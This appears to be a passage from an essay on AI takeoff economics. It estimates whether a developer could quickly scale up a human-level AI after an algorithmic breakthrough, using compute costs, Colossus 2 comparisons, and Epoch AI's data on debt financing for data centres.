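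One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but offers counterexamples including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcase design never attracted hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so that example is weak evidence about AI. The chain reaction is a closer match, because a scientific discovery suddenly made a far more powerful technology possible. His better argument is that the brain proves an undiscovered algorithm exists, though not that a computer could run it cheaply.

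Nobody knows what a hundred times more computation would do for such an algorithm either. Byrnes says that today's scaling laws wouldn't apply to it, which makes his optimism about its low cost hard to refute, but also means that those laws can't be used to show that a larger version would be superintelligent. A brain-like AI might learn mostly from experience, one step at a time, in which case extra chips might do little to speed it up.

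A less extreme surprise would also leave the developer plenty of room to scale up. Suppose a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP with 2026 methods, which would cost about $1.4 trillion at 2026 rental prices. If a developer finds a method that needs 10,000 times less computation, the run costs about $140 million. Developers normally test new ideas in small runs, so the first human-level AI might appear in an experiment while the developer's largest machines were in use for other work. The developer could then repeat the run at 100 times the size in about three months, using only its research machines.

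If the new method needed 1,000 times less computation, the first run would cost about $1.4 billion, and a hundredfold repeat would need 25 times the computing power of Colossus 2. The developer would again have to wait for new machines. To avoid that wait, the discovery has to bring the cost of human-level AI far below the developer's budget at once, not just within it. A 10,000-fold gain equals more than eight years of progress if algorithms normally improve threefold a year, or four years if they improve tenfold.

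### What a rapid scale-up would require

If the first human-level system cost $10 billion, a leading developer could quickly repeat the run at ten times the size using machines it already has, provided that one run can use several sites and the company is willing to interrupt its research.

A rapid hundredfold repeat would require the developer to rent or take over most of the extra machines from other companies, because it couldn't build them within months. The developer would also have to make one run work across dozens of sites and find lenders willing to commit a few hundred billion dollars.

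The money might be available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors charged 8.5% interest on $4.5 billion of this debt, which financed equipment without a guarantee from the supplier, Broadcom. They charged 5.75% on a much larger loan that Broadcom had guaranteed and that Anthropic's equipment company had to repay first. Broadcom and its financial partners hope to support more than 20 gigawatts of such projects by the end of 2028. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, less than the $44 billion assumed in the table. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion, about three-quarters of the price of the hundredfold repeat.

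But several developers would share those 20 gigawatts, and in the equipment deal the lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive. A developer that wanted $1 trillion quickly would need lenders to hand over money before there were any machines they could seize if it defaulted. Epoch AI also published this analysis in August 2026, before lenders became more nervous in the autumn.

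With a $100 billion system, even the tenfold repeat needs about 24 times the computing power of Colossus 2. A private developer could do it quickly only if it already controlled most of the chips due over the following year or two. The American government could do it sooner by pooling the country's machines, which had about 22 times the computing power of Colossus 2 in autumn 2026. That would take an emergency order, since the owners would lose the income from nearly all their AI customers. If the $100 billion is only the run price, the first system costs $1.5 trillion and a tenfold repeat would cost nearly half of annual American output, so neither a company nor a government could do it quickly.

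A $10 billion run falls between these cases. Its tenfold repeat costs $1.5 trillion, which would require a national project or investors willing to put more than a year of the industry's capital spending into one developer. The hundredfold repeat costs more than any country could spend on it in peacetime.

No developer could quickly scale up from a $1 trillion system just by spending more. By the time one company could assemble such a system, in about 2028, all the world's AI chips together would have only about six times the system's computing power, so even a government that seized every chip couldn't do a run ten times as large in the same time. Jones thought in 2020 that spending $1 trillion on one model might take a company worth $100 trillion or a national effort like Apollo. For the next tenfold increase, AI would first have to make the economy much larger, perhaps by building chip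 factories and power plants far faster than people can. Until then, the developer would have to rely on better algorithms and wait for cheaper chips.
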